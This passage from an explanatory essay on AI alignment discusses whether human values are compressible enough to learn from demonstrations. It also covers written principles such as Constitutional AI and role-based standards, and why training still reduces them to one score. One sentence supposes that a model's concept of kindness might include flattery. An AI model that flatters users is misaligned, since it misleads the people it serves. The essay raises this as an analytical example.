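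Another reply is that human values may be more compressible than they appear. *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, a forum post, proposes that evolution passed human motivation through a few narrow channels, and that lossy compression would be expected to produce inconsistent values. It estimates that a system learning from people's behaviour would need at least 20 billion demonstrations if values had 1,000 dimensions, and about 1/200 as many if they had 10. The author is confident that fewer dimensions would reduce the number of demonstrations needed, but is not confident in the figures.

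The post cites evidence that a few directions inside a language model account for much of its trained preferences. A commenter objected that this doesn't make goodness simple. A model may also represent elephants with one direction, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single number, because the number is useful only to a receiver that already has the concept.

In compression, a short code can work if the decoder already has much of the information needed to reconstruct the message. Language models learn much about human values from text, so an objective may only need to select among concepts they already have. Such an objective would be far easier to specify than the bound of Marklund and colleagues implies. But a short code can produce the wrong result when the decoder's concepts differ from the sender's. For example, if the model's concept of "kindness" includes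 flattery, selecting that concept more precisely will not exclude flattery.

### Written principles

Developers can also write down how a system should behave. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, and developers then train it on the revisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems should follow standards that suit their roles, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. They think human preferences are better used as evidence about the standards than as the target. They suggest a good assistant would admit uncertainty about what a user wants, leave hard choices to the user, let the user's values develop without manipulating them, and respect other people.

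Written principles can address several problems that a single score hides. A developer can use them to instruct the assistant to explain a trade-off instead of resolving it, or to check a dangerous answer more carefully than a trivial one. People can read the principles and object before training starts, which is much harder with a reward model's parameters. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles also improved the conduct of its older models, which is some evidence that principles affect behaviour beyond the cases a developer has tested.

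However, principles don't remove the need for a measure. Wang points out that developers using Constitutional AI still settle trade-offs during training, when they construct a reward that combines the principles in one number. The principles can also conflict in ways that no ranking resolves. If a grieving user asks whether a different decision would have saved a relative's life, honesty and kindness may favour different answers, and whoever interprets a document that requires both has to weigh them. During training, that is usually a rater or another model, whose judgement then becomes a score.
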